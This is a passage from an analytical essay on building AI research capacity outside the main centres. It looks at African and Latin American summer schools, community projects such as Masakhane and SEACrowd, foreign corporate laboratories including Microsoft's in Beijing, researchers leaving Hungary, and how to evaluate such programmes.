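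The numbers so far are mixed. African journal articles on machine learning increased more than tenfold between 2017 and 2021, growing much faster than in the previous seven years. But machine learning was growing rapidly everywhere, and Egypt, which has never hosted the Indaba's main meeting, produced more of the articles than any other African country. Little has visibly changed at the leading conferences. Africa had two first authors at NeurIPS 2025, eight years after the first Indaba.

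Khipu, a similar school for Latin America, first met in Uruguay in 2019. None of the region's nine first authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in Uruguay, but students come to Khipu from across the region, so its effects may appear in other countries.

SEACrowd, a South-East Asian project, is closer to Masakhane. Its contributors gathered scattered datasets covering nearly 1,000 languages, put them into a common format and tested AI models on 36 of the region's languages. Contributors earned points for their work, and those with enough points were named as authors on the resulting 2024 paper. This gives people who collect or check data a clear way to earn academic credit, which they seldom get on commercial projects.

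### Who controls the research

Chan and colleagues argue that including poorer countries in AI often means giving them work without power. Their first example is data labelling, marking up images or text that companies use to train models. Workers at Samasource, which hires in East Africa, earned about $8 a day, while the company took in $19 million in 2019. The work is repetitive, teaches few technical skills and rarely leads to a better job.

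Chan and colleagues' other example is the branch laboratory. They cite a CSET study of 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. About 68 per cent of the laboratories were outside the United States, but 68 per cent of the staff were inside it. Chan and colleagues conclude that the foreign laboratories were half as large on average, but these percentages imply that the average foreign laboratory had less than a quarter of the staff of an American one. Only four of the 62 were in Africa. The first heads of Google's laboratory in Ghana and Microsoft's in Kenya both came from posts abroad, although the head of Google's was from Senegal.

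Masakhane largely avoids this problem. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, it describes its members as researchers, "not just annotators or translators." They choose the languages and tasks and are named as authors on the papers, though they still depend on others for computing power.

Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, which the company founded in 1998 next to Tsinghua University, shows that a foreign-owned laboratory can also help its host country a great deal. MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) traces the backgrounds of the four researchers who wrote the laboratory's most famous paper, ResNet (2015), which made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. By July 2019 the paper had 25,256 citations, the most of any paper in any field from the previous five years. All four researchers earned their degrees in mainland China or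 Hong Kong, and none appears to have lived elsewhere before publishing the paper.

All four later left Microsoft. One went to Facebook in California, two joined the Chinese company Megvii, and one co-founded a self-driving car company in Beijing. Other former staff became senior executives at Alibaba and Baidu. Microsoft describes this network of alumni as one of its greatest contributions to Chinese research, and MacroPolo also thinks China's AI industry would have developed much later without the laboratory.

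The laboratory trained these researchers, but most of them stayed in China because other employers there hired them. Africa has far fewer such employers. People who leave Google's laboratory in Accra can start companies, as its first head did in Senegal, but many others may have to go abroad to continue their research.

Corporate research in Africa has continued since 2021, still mostly under foreign ownership. A foreign company's branch laboratory can work on local needs. Google's Accra team, for example, used satellite images to produce Open Buildings, a free map of buildings across the continent. In 2025 Google announced $37 million of support for African AI and opened a community centre in Accra. InstaDeep, founded in Tunis, became one of the best-known AI companies to come out of Africa, but by then its headquarters were in London, and the German drug company BioNTech bought it in 2023.

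The laboratories' effect on leading conferences has been small. Ghana had no first authors at NeurIPS 2025, six years after Google opened its laboratory there, and Kenya had one. These laboratories may still train people who publish elsewhere or build products. Tracking where their former employees go, as MacroPolo did for ResNet, would show whether the researchers they train stay in Africa.

### Missing failures and comparison groups

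Researchers and journalists are much more likely to write about a university that rises quickly than about one that spends heavily and stays obscure. Anyone who studies only MBZUAI could conclude that hiring famous professors works, without learning how often it fails.

Hungary is one of the few countries documented to have struggled to keep its successful researchers. Tapolcai and colleagues identified 56 computer scientists who had published with a Hungarian affiliation and had the equivalent of at least 12 papers at the highest-rated conferences. Of these, 43 now do research abroad and only 12 in Hungary. Tapolcai and colleagues partly blame national rules that reward journal articles over conference papers. That is plausible, but pay and funding probably matter more, since China's cash rewards also favored journals and its researchers still succeeded at conferences.

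Summer schools could produce much better evidence of their effects at little cost. The Indaba gets more applications than it can accept. If it chose by lottery among equally qualified applicants near the cut-off, researchers could compare the later publications and careers of those who won a place and those who didn't. Both groups would have started with the same ambition, so any lasting difference would be hard to attribute to anything but the school.
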